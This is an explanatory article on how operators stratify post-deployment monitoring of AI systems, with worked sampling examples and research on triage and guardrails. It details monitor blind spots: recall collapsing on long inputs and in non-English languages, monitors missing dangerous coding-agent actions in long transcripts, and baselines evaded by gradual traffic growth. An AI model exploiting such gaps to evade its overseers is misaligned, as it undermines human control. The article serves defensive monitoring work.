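# Stratified monitoring of deployed AI systems: how operators define edge cases and what their classifiers miss

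## Why operators watch some traffic more closely than the rest

Testing an AI system before release covers the situations its testers thought of. Users then bring it others, and the same model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Operators therefore also monitor the system after release, which means they collect records of what it does and examine them for signs that something has gone wrong.

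An operator with a million conversations a day cannot examine them all with equal care. Many operators divide their traffic (the requests, conversations and agent runs that the system handles) into non-overlapping groups and examine some much more closely than others. Survey statisticians call such groups strata, so this practice is called stratified monitoring. The simplest version has two strata. The routine stratum holds traffic that looks ordinary, and the edge stratum holds traffic that looks unusual, difficult or high-stakes. The operator examines a small share of the routine stratum and a larger share of the edge stratum. The share examined is called the sampling rate. A rule or model called the triage classifier decides which stratum each request enters. A failure is any output or action the operator would want to know about, from a harmful answer to an agent deleting files without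 permission.

### Logs, monitors and reviewers

Operators monitor a system using its log, a stored record of inputs and outputs, which for a chatbot are prompts and replies. The log of an agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with software tools, must also include those steps. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, that an agent can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action.

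According to the same review, ordinary software monitoring is not enough because an AI system's replies can get worse while the system stays online, returns well-formed text and shows no error messages. Engineers who watch only response times and server load will see a healthy service. Naveed and colleagues call these silent failures, and a person or a program has to check the content of the replies to find them.

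After the triage classifier assigns a request, a monitor reviews it. The monitor can be another classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a person. Operators can chain monitors, starting with the least expensive to run. Microsoft documents such a chain for the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. Classifiers label harmful text and images in prompts and replies and grade their severity. Other algorithms score each customer's pattern of use, for instance by how often severe content recurs. A language model may review a sample of what these steps flag, and employees step in where the automated review's confidence is too low. According to its privacy documentation, Microsoft lets those employees open a conversation only if the system has flagged it or found it to be part of a suspicious pattern, so they never read what the automated steps treated as ordinary. By contrast, AWS's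 *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a fully automated process in which no employee reads users' prompts or the models' replies.

Operators can monitor traffic in real time or offline. In real-time monitoring, a classifier checks the prompt and the reply while the user waits, and stops the reply if it detects prohibited content. Offline monitoring examines logged traffic afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes both for the company's Claude models. Real-time classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while more powerful offline classifiers search for jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get past such safeguards. Offline classifiers can be larger and slower because no user is waiting for them, but by the time they find a harmful answer, the user already has it. The operator can still close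 the account or repair the safeguard.

Operators do stratified monitoring mainly offline, because there they can choose how much to examine and when. It can also cover internal traffic as well as customer traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended offline monitoring to most forms of internal agent use, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company samples its internal traffic at differing rates.

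### Rarity, cost and privacy

Failures are rare, which is one reason operators don't simply read as many randomly drawn conversations as their budget allows. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), both at Amazon, address this problem in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* for classification models, which sort cases into categories. On one of their test sets, a proprietary one of 342,035 cases, the model was wrong 0.44% of the time. An operator who pays for expert labels on a hundred random cases from that set will find, on average, less than half an error. The remaining labels will confirm that the model was right, which the operator mostly knew already. Errors are also easier to identify in this setting than in chatbot conversations, because each case has a single correct category. Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot's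 advice on a legal dispute failed at all.

Human review is also expensive. A reviewer has to read the whole exchange and know the operator's policies, and sometimes has to know pharmacology or Tagalog as well. If each conversation takes a person three minutes, reviewing ten thousand a day takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A million a day would take 6,250 people. Using language models as judges lowers the cost, but they also make mistakes, and finding those mistakes requires human reviewers.

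The third drawback is a loss of privacy for users. People tell chatbots about their health and their marriages, and companies give them confidential documents. For this reason, Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of prompt storage and human review, but warns that detection may then be less accurate. Under zero data retention, a stricter arrangement, the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. An offline monitor then has nothing to review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a compromise in which logs are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls. When the automated systems flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it. This improves privacy, but the customer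 has to staff the alert queue.

Privacy also bears on which conversations an operator should read. When a classifier has marked a conversation as suspicious, the operator has at least some reason to open it. A random audit selects conversations regardless of their risk scores, so most of them will belong to people who have done nothing to attract attention. This is a reason to keep the sampling rate in the routine stratum low, but not to set it at zero, as the following figures indicate.

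### An invented deployment

Operators seldom publish the numbers needed for worked examples, so the examples in this and later sections use an invented deployment. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1,000 are failures.

| | Conversations a day | True failures | Failure rate | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge stratum | 50,000 | 600 | 1.2% | 83 |
| Routine stratum | 950,000 | 400 | about 0.042% | 2,375 |
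| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The operator can review 10,000 conversations a day, or one in every hundred. We assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read and never mistake a good answer for a bad one. No real reviewer is this accurate, but the assumption separates sampling errors from errors of judgement.

The triage classifier in this deployment works fairly well, putting 5% of the traffic into an edge stratum that contains 60% of the failures. A reviewer there finds a failure about 28 times as often as a reviewer in the routine stratum, which is the reason to stratify. But the routine stratum is so large that its tiny failure rate still amounts to 400 failures a day, and the edge stratum alone holds five times as much traffic as the operator can read.

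The table's perfect reviewers are unrealistic, but it matters more that the table gives the true number of failures. A real operator wants to learn that number, and knows only how many conversations are in each stratum and how many failures reviewers have found.

### Catching failures and counting them

An operator may review conversations to catch individual failures or to estimate how often failures happen. Anthropic says offline monitoring may identify jailbreaks that people are using or measure the rate at which people discover them. The two purposes call for different choices of what to read, but they are easy to confuse because the same staff read the same logs for both.

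When the aim is to catch failures, each one found is useful in itself because the operator can suspend an account, correct an answer or fix a bug. It therefore makes sense to read where failures are most common. An operator estimating the failure rate uses each failure found as evidence about the ones nobody found, for example to learn whether the new model does worse than the old one or whether last month's safeguard made any difference. This requires every conversation to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro work only on estimation. They judge a sampling method by its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the estimated failure rate and the true one, and not by how many failures it finds.

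If the operator in the invented deployment spends all 10,000 reviews on conversations drawn at random from the day's traffic, the sample will contain about ten failures. This is a poor way to catch failures, since about 990 go unseen, but it gives a tolerable estimate of how many there are. The sample is a hundredth of the traffic, so the operator multiplies by 100 and gets about 1,000. The count varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2 failures. On about nineteen days in twenty, the reviewers will find between 4 and 16 failures, and the operator's estimate will be between 400 and 1,600. Over thirty days they will find about 300, and the estimated daily average will be within about 11% of the truth nineteen times in twenty, provided the underlying rate holds steady.

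Reviewing only the edge stratum finds failures twelve times as fast but gives no information about the 400 failures in the routine stratum. An operator who applied the edge stratum's 1.2% failure rate to the whole system would report 12,000 failures a day, and one who assumed that the edge stratum held all the failures would report 600. Both numbers are wrong, and the operator could not discover this from the edge stratum alone. How to divide reviews between the strata depends on how much the operator values finding failures relative to estimating their overall rate.

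Published enforcement figures count what an operator caught and acted on, although readers tend to take them as measures of how much misuse occurs. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. If the next figure is higher, the cause could be more misuse, more customers or better detection, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

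### What NIST found about the state of practice

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), a study of how practitioners see such monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, though the study also reports over 250 participants. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

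The result is a catalogue of what practitioners find difficult. It does not measure how common each practice is, and its material dates from mid-2025, which is old for this field. Still, these difficulties lead operators to stratify their monitoring. Attendees spoke of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", the added expense of keeping a person in the loop, and the especially high cost of checking long agent tasks. They thought some organisations avoid monitoring because of the cost. Rao and colleagues also report a trade-off between protecting users' privacy and seeing enough detail. They found that operators often lack ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to judge outputs against, and that logs are scattered across distributed systems. They cite one paper that expresses doubt that human reviewers can keep pace with live systems at all.

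Practitioners most wanted a standard they could trust. One attendee complained of having no standards for judging post-deployment monitoring. Others did not know which tools anyone had vetted, or what to do once they found an anomaly. The later review by Naveed and colleagues suggests a reason for this lack of trust. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests done offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report evaluations in live production. The evidence for monitoring generative AI consists largely of vendors' claims.

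Attendees also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Stratified monitoring is prone to it because an operator who reads mostly edge-stratum traffic learns mostly about the failures that occur there, and may come to believe the system has no others.

Rao and colleagues record questions but no consensus about when and how often to monitor. One question is whether monitoring should follow a fixed schedule or respond to events such as a new release. One attendee asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Operators of a stratified system have to decide when and how often to check both the traffic and the triage classifier, because the classifier's definition of ordinary traffic may go out of date as people find new uses for the model.

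Attendees asked whether the scope of monitoring should depend on risk or on the particular use case, and the study leaves the question open. Operators who run an edge stratum have decided that risk should determine how closely they monitor traffic. They therefore need a way to tell which traffic is risky from a request and its context.

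## What makes a single request an edge case: length, vocabulary, language and topic

People call a request an edge case for at least four reasons: it is rare, the model is likely to get it wrong, a wrong answer could do serious harm, or it is unlike anything the operator tested before release. Because these properties only partly overlap, a triage classifier built to find one of them will let many requests with the others into the routine stratum.

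| Request | Rare? | Difficult for the model? | High-stakes? | Unlike anything tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | No | No | Yes | No |
| A sonnet about a parking meter, in the voice of a tax inspector | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| "The shopper said my card was declined", sent to a grocery chatbot | No | Yes | No | No |
| An agent's first job with an accounting tool installed that morning | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |

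The declined-card example comes from Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Wu explains in *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* that Instacart's shoppers pay in the store with company cards, so a chatbot that responds with advice about the customer's own digital wallet has misunderstood the problem. The request is worded normally, but it is difficult to interpret without knowing how the shoppers pay.

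An edge case can be rare, difficult, high-stakes or unlike anything tested, and an operator needs different information to find each kind. The log alone is enough to count rare requests. To find difficult ones, the operator needs grades for earlier answers. The operator has to judge the stakes in advance, because they depend on what the user does with the answer, which the log seldom records. To tell whether a request is unlike anything tested, the operator needs a record of the tests.

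An operator choosing which requests to review should consider the chance that a request ends in failure, multiplied by the damage the failure would do. Difficulty determines the chance of failure, and stakes determine the damage. Rare requests deserve extra attention only if the model fails on them more often. This is plausible because the model had fewer examples to learn from, but the operator has to check. Untested requests deserve some attention because their failure rate is unknown, and reviewing a few helps the operator estimate it.

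Engineers who work on automated driving often use narrower terms. An edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific attention in the design, such as a sofa in the fast lane. A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each ordinary, such as low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings. Chatbots have corner cases too. An operator may have tested long conversations, conversations in Swahili and conversations about medicines without ever testing a long conversation in Swahili about a medicine.

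Operators use a request's length, vocabulary, language and topic as stand-ins for its difficulty and stakes, because a program can compute those four properties but can't measure difficulty or stakes directly.

### Length

Length is the easiest of these properties to compute. Operators count either tokens (the word fragments that language models process) or turns (the messages that the user and the model exchange). *Sample or Throttle High-Volume LLM Telemetry*, documentation from Cribl, which sells log-handling software, describes a typical rule that keeps every request above a chosen number of tokens, a small sample of the short ones, and every record that shows errors or safeguard activity. The rule is meant to save storage and computing costs while keeping a full record of expensive requests, but those are not necessarily the requests that go wrong. A token threshold also treats languages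 unequally, because many systems split a sentence in Burmese or Amharic into several times as many tokens as its English equivalent.

Long conversations could contain more failures because they contain more replies. If every reply has a 0.02% chance of being a failure, no matter how late it comes in the conversation, a conversation with five replies has about a 0.1% chance of containing one, which is the average in the invented deployment. A conversation with a hundred replies has about a 2% chance, but the operator gains nothing by sending reviewers to it because it also takes about twenty times as long to read. Length is worth using as a criterion if the failure rate per reply rises with it.

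OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that the company's safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. The statement gives no rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, which the company had chosen because they were likely to produce failures. Both statements are the company's own account, but the first is easier to believe because it admits a weakness.

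Results from outside studies are less uniform. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated users pursued harmful aims over many turns, and several models gave safe replies less often as the conversations went on. The study doesn't attribute the decline to length alone, and a user who keeps pressing for something harmful is different from one who is merely talkative. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes-or-no questions placed in conversations of varying length. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, became more accurate as conversations grew. Another model became less accurate after misleading information and also answered "I don't know" less often.

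The evidence that length harms monitors is stronger. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 configurations of guardrails, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. They placed passages with known labels in neutral text from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. At the longest setting, recall for unsafe passages was on average 50 percentage points lower than at the shortest, while accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points. Recall fell from 84% to 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a guardrail from OpenAI with downloadable weights, but from 86% to under 1% for WildGuard.

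To find out why, the researchers ran a control in which they repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the whole input. Recall fell from 85% to 68% in the control, but from 76% to 25% when neutral text filled the space. Most of the loss therefore comes from the unsafe passage being a small share of the input, and a smaller part comes from length itself. This suggests cutting long inputs into pieces and classifying each piece. With settings matched to input length, this chunking improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%.

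An operator who uses a guardrail's flags to decide whether long conversations are risky could considerably underestimate the risk. With recall of 76% on short inputs and 25% on long ones, the long group would need three times as many unsafe passages as the short group to produce the same number of flags. Trouble in real conversations may build up over many messages, whereas in the test material it sits in one passage, but there is little reason to expect guardrails to do better on trouble that is spread out.

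Large general-purpose models have the same weakness. *Classifier context rot* found that frontier models monitoring coding agents missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often in very long transcripts. The size of the effect varies between monitors. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session results gave no sign of this, so an operator can't infer how a monitor handles long inputs from its published accuracy on short ones. Sometimes the cause is a simple input limit. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a component that read only the first 256 tokens. In a test that placed the question and answer after a retrieved document, the component judged every input longer than 1,000 tokens without receiving either.

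Language models that grade long answers also have trouble. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that earlier tests of such judges used answers averaging between 94 and 446 tokens. Their own test uses research reports, surveys, stories and other texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, and compares the models' judgements with those of experts. Without a marking guide or reference answer, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts 39% of the time on average and GLM-5.1 61%. Accuracy did not simply decline with length, and the effect of length differed between datasets. Judging whether a long report is coherent is a different task from judging a paragraph, so the low scores can't be attributed to the token count.

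A length rule misses the question about ibuprofen, which takes one line to ask and perhaps three to answer. It also sends reviewers many long, successful conversations about spreadsheets. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers how to evaluate AI products, list reviewing extreme values, such as those for response time or the number of tool calls, among the common ways to choose records. But they warn that "An extreme value may have nothing to do with quality." They recommend reviewing unusually long records when looking for a rare failure that is known to be associated with length. In *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (2025), they describe such generic metrics as exploration signals, which can help find records worth reading even when they don't measure quality. They also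 recommend including some randomly chosen records in every batch to catch failures that current signals miss.

An operator can test the connection between length and failure in its own traffic. Suppose that the longest 5% of conversations in the invented deployment held 8% of the failures. That would be 80 failures among 50,000 conversations, or 0.16%, compared with 0.097% for the rest. Length would then be a weak signal compared with the invented triage classifier, whose edge stratum holds the same amount of traffic but 60% of the failures. One day of reviews would not establish that length mattered. Reviewers who read 5,000 long conversations and 5,000 others would find about eight failures in the first group and five in the second, and chance alone often produces a gap that size. After thirty days the counts would be about 240 and 145, which would be convincing evidence.

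### Rare words and unfamiliar requests

The simplest test of vocabulary is word frequency. A program looks up how common each word is in a large body of text and flags requests that contain many uncommon ones. Perplexity also takes context into account. A language model reads the request and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a request of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

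(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had been choosing each token from 20 equally likely options. Higher numbers mean worse prediction. Since models learn to predict the text they train on, high perplexity suggests that a request is unlike most of their training data, and the model may answer it less well.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, one unusual token raises it much more in a short request than in a long one. A request of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2 has a perplexity of about 4.5. Replacing the last token with one whose probability is 0.01 more than doubles the perplexity, to about 9.5. The same replacement in a request of 100 tokens raises it by only 3%.

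Misspellings, serial numbers, surnames and poems all raise perplexity, and most of them are harmless. A teenager's hurried message has higher perplexity than an adult's calm question about a dangerous dose. Perplexity and word frequency can both help find requests the model may misread, but neither measures how much harm could result.

Text features work better when an operator uses data to weight them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses them to predict when a language model acting as judge will be reliable. The features include the number of words, the number of words with more than two syllables, and the density of named entities. Reliability here means agreement with a trusted verdict on similar texts, which is narrow enough to check. An operator with enough graded conversations can test whether the same kinds of features predict failures, and drop those that don't.

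Another approach compares whole requests. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives similar texts similar lists. A program then measures how far a new request lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. A large distance indicates that the request is rare if the reference set is last month's log, or that nobody tested anything like it if the set is the pre-release tests. Operators looking for untested requests should use the pre-release tests, because a popular new use of the model soon stops being rare in the log but may still be untested.

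Length also affects measures based on distance. KNNGuard, the guardrail in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, scores the risk of an input from its nearest labelled neighbours. When the reference set held only prompts of up to 256 tokens, inputs of more than 1,000 tokens fell in a different region of the space, and one of the guardrail's two scoring methods had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An operator who measures novelty in the same way may find that every long request seems novel.

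Instacart's work on grocery searches offers some evidence that rare requests fail more often. *Building The Intent Engine*, by Zhu, Shu and colleagues, describes "tail" queries, such as "2% reduced-fat ultra-pasteurized chocolate milk", which had too few past clicks and purchases for the company's older models to learn from. It separates these from broad queries like "healthy food", which are common but difficult because they could refer to dozens of categories. For one task, labelling the products and brands named in a query, a query counts as rare if the system has no stored answer for it. The system sends these queries, about 2% of the total, to a small language model trained for the task. After Instacart introduced the model, complaints about poor results for tail queries fell by 50%.

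The rare queries had been going wrong, and a better model fixed many of them without extra review. The lookup would not work for a chatbot, though. Shoppers type "milk" millions of times, but people seldom send a chatbot the same paragraph twice, so nearly every conversation would count as rare. Operators have to group similar requests first, and the common groups change over time. *Tame Complexity By Scoping LLM Evals* describes a team that sorted its conversations into roughly 40 topics. Five or six topics accounted for most of the conversations in any one season, but those topics changed with the seasons. So a rarity threshold set in April may send half of October's ordinary traffic to the edge stratum.

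### Language

Software can identify the language of most requests, but it makes errors on very short messages and on those that switch language mid-sentence. Language might predict failure because the model and the monitor may both have learned from less text in some languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guardrail, argues that a guardrail can do well in English and badly in other languages, even if it can reason in them, because its training never covered the boundary between safe and unsafe in those languages.

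*OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guardrails on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts for testing how well they detect toxic language. The F1 scores below combine recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe). A perfect score is 100.

| Guardrail | English | Korean | Arabic | Languages not listed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
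| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 52.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B (strict) | 92.1 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37.6 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |

An operator who chose a guardrail by its English scores would pick NemoGuard, which barely works in Arabic. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, built for many languages, lose only a few points. Llama Guard 4 performs better in other languages than in English, but it is poor in all of them, including English.

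The losses are large in African languages as well. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) started with questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. They used language models to turn these questions into safety rules and into conversations that follow or break the rules, and translated both into ten languages. The F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B fell from 97 in English to 78 when both rules and conversations were in an African language. The 120B version fell from 95 to 52, so a larger guardrail is not necessarily safer. NemoGuard fell from 37 to 1, while PolyGuard rose slightly, from 58 to 61. Across the models examined by language, the error rate ranged from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

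Some of this may be due to poor translations by Google Translate. The researchers discarded pairs that scored below a quality threshold, which they set by asking one native speaker in each of four languages to check 20 examples. Only 39 test entries remained for Nyanja. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that benchmarks also tend to mix the effect of the language with the effects of the particular prompts and models, so averages across languages should be read with care. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain drops of 20 to 40 points on translations of the same material.

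The models that answer users may now be almost as safe in languages with little training data as in other languages. MultiJail, a well-known test from 2023, found that models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with little training data. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats the test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. They gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The test covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives equally good tax advice in Javanese.

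These results make a request's language a better reason to distrust the monitor than to expect the model to fail. If an operator moved Arabic conversations into the edge stratum and ran an English-trained guardrail over all of them, it would mostly get more wrong verdicts. The operator needs a monitor that works in Arabic, or reviewers who read it. Unlike selecting by length, selecting by language also means that the operator reads the private conversations of Arabic speakers more often than those of English speakers who asked the same things. An operator can avoid some of this by testing its monitors in each language on prepared examples instead of users' conversations.

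### Sensitive topics

Topic is the only one of these criteria that bears directly on stakes. The operator lists sensitive subjects, usually from its own policies, and trains or instructs a classifier to recognise them. OpenAI treats threats against other people as an edge stratum of this sort. The company says that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to specialised pipelines, where a small team trained on its policies reviews them and can ban accounts.

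In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of three mental health risks.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Users per million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 0.03% |

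The rows overlap, since one person can show several signs. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods develop. OpenAI's May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, describes such cases as uncommon and gives no new percentages.

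Signs this rare are hard to detect without many false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.05% of the conversations in the invented deployment, or 500 a day, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A topic classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations would flag 475 real cases and 9,995 false ones. Fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct, and the flags would exceed the day's review budget. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger.

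The model may have answered well in most of the 475 real cases. OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but doesn't publish the rate itself. In deliberately difficult test conversations, the updated model complied with the company's standards 91% of the time and the previous version 77%. OpenAI says error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians who rated the same replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

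High stakes do not make a topic harder to monitor, either. On Abdullahi and colleagues' English conversations, guardrails had average error rates of 6.5% for politics and government, 6.3% for culture and religion, 5.7% for health and 5.3% for education. The researchers see a pattern of more errors where the right answer depends on local norms. The pattern may be real, but the whole range is little more than one percentage point, compared with 20 points between Swahili and Nyanja. An operator can learn much more from a topic about how bad a mistake would be than about where mistakes will occur.

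A topic list also reflects the concerns of whoever wrote it. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines in 13 jurisdictions, and tested guardrail models on queries written to break or respect them. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which uses a fixed set of general categories, caught 44% of the plainly worded violations. Gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 94%, but also flagged 27% of the permitted queries. When the queries included realistic professional and local context, the detection rates fell to 4% and 72%. The comparison favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because it was given the relevant rule with each query. Operators can only give a monitor the right rule if they know beforehand which rule a conversation might break.

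Operators improve their topic lists with experience, often after something has gone wrong. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm, and gave an example of what they could miss: a user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise the danger or might treat the message as playful, and a classifier that looks for despair would not flag it. By October, the company was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

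Operators can also sample by topic without deciding which topics are dangerous. Instacart evaluates its chatbot using what Wu calls "stratified sampling based on topic distribution", so that the sample covers the range of things customers ask about. Engineers can then see whether the chatbot is failing on refunds or late deliveries, which would not appear on a list of sensitive topics but are where a grocery chatbot is likely to fail. Most of the reviews cover ordinary matters, which suits a company whose worst common error is an unhelpful answer, but the method would be a poor way to find suicidal users.

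Classifiers that examine one message at a time can also miss risks that are apparent only from earlier messages. A request for help with a letter to one's children is ordinary, unless it follows an evening of messages about wanting to die. In its May 2026 update, OpenAI reports training ChatGPT to use such earlier signs when it interprets a later request. In tests built to resemble long, high-risk conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, though the company doesn't state the rates before and after. For signs that appear in separate conversations, OpenAI now has a model write short factual notes that ChatGPT can consult later.

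## Unusual users, linked requests and whole channels of use

An operator who examines requests one at a time will miss some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the credentials that let a company's software call a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests sent with a stolen key appear to come from the rightful customer, so the operator's best clue may be a change in how that customer's account is used.

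To notice this, the operator needs criteria for accounts as well as requests. An account may be one person's login or a company's key, which may carry requests from thousands of the company's customers. Each of the usual warning signs also has innocent causes.

| Sign | Possible misuse | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Copying the model's answers to train a rival | Translating a product catalogue |
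| A burst after a quiet period | Automated attempts to get past a safeguard | A deadline |
| A sudden change of subject | A stolen login | A new job |
| Near-identical text from many accounts | One person running fake accounts | A class doing the same homework |

High volume is most useful as a sign of misuse when the misuse requires it. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, is one example. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. A single account collecting that many might stand out, but a hundred accounts collecting 100 each probably would not. The operator therefore has to find accounts that belong together, for instance through shared payment cards, network addresses or wording. Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations, can help.

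### Measuring a departure from normal

To tell whether an account has changed, the operator needs a baseline, which is a description of how the account normally behaves. Anthropic mentions "a rolling window of traffic", meaning recent records that newer ones keep replacing, but its announcement gives no scoring formula. In a simple statistical version, a program counts an account's conversations on each of the last 30 days. It then computes the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. The score for a new day is

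z = (today's count − mean) / standard deviation

An account that averages 20 conversations a day, with a standard deviation of 6, scores 5 on a day with 50 conversations. High scores are much more common than a bell curve implies, because people have deadlines and holidays, and their scripts get stuck in loops. Under a bell curve, an account would score above 5 about once in 3.5 million days. It is safer to rank accounts by score and review as many as the budget allows.

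Comparing an account with its own history can also fail. A single earlier day with 200 conversations would raise this account's mean to about 26 and its standard deviation above 30, and today's 50 would then score less than 1. Medians are less sensitive to such days, but they don't help against an attacker who adds a little traffic each day, because the baseline rises too. New accounts have no history, so the operator has to compare them with similar accounts. A criminal who only ever uses an account for crime never departs from its baseline.

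To detect changes of subject, a program can sort a customer's requests by topic and compare this week's shares with the usual ones. Suppose the requests are usually 70% programming, 20% email and 10% other things. This week they are 20% programming, 10% email, 60% network intrusion and 10% other things. The absolute changes add up to 50 + 10 + 60 + 0 = 120 percentage points. Half of that, 60%, is the share of the traffic that has changed topic. A security consultant starting a new contract could produce the same figure.

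A program can find near-identical messages by breaking each one into overlapping runs of five words, then dividing the number of runs two messages share by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Unrelated messages share almost none. A 50-word message has 46 runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 41 of 51 distinct runs, or about 80%. Rewording the whole message defeats this test. An encoder can still match the two versions by meaning, but it will also match messages from unrelated users who want the same thing.

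Using many measures increases false alarms. If 20 independent measures each flag one in 1,000 harmless accounts, together they flag about one in 50.

### Why most unusual users are harmless

Suppose the million daily conversations in the hypothetical deployment come from 200,000 accounts, 40 of which are misusing the system. An anomaly score flags 75% of the misusers and 1% of everyone else.

| | Accounts | Flagged accounts |
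|---|---|---|
| Misusing the system | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless | 199,960 | about 2,000 |
| All | 200,000 | about 2,030 |

Only about one flagged account in 68 is misusing the system. The score is 75 times as likely to flag a misusing account as a harmless one, but harmless accounts outnumber misusing ones 5,000 to 1. Half of the flags would be correct if the score flagged only 0.015% of harmless accounts and still caught the same 30 misusers.

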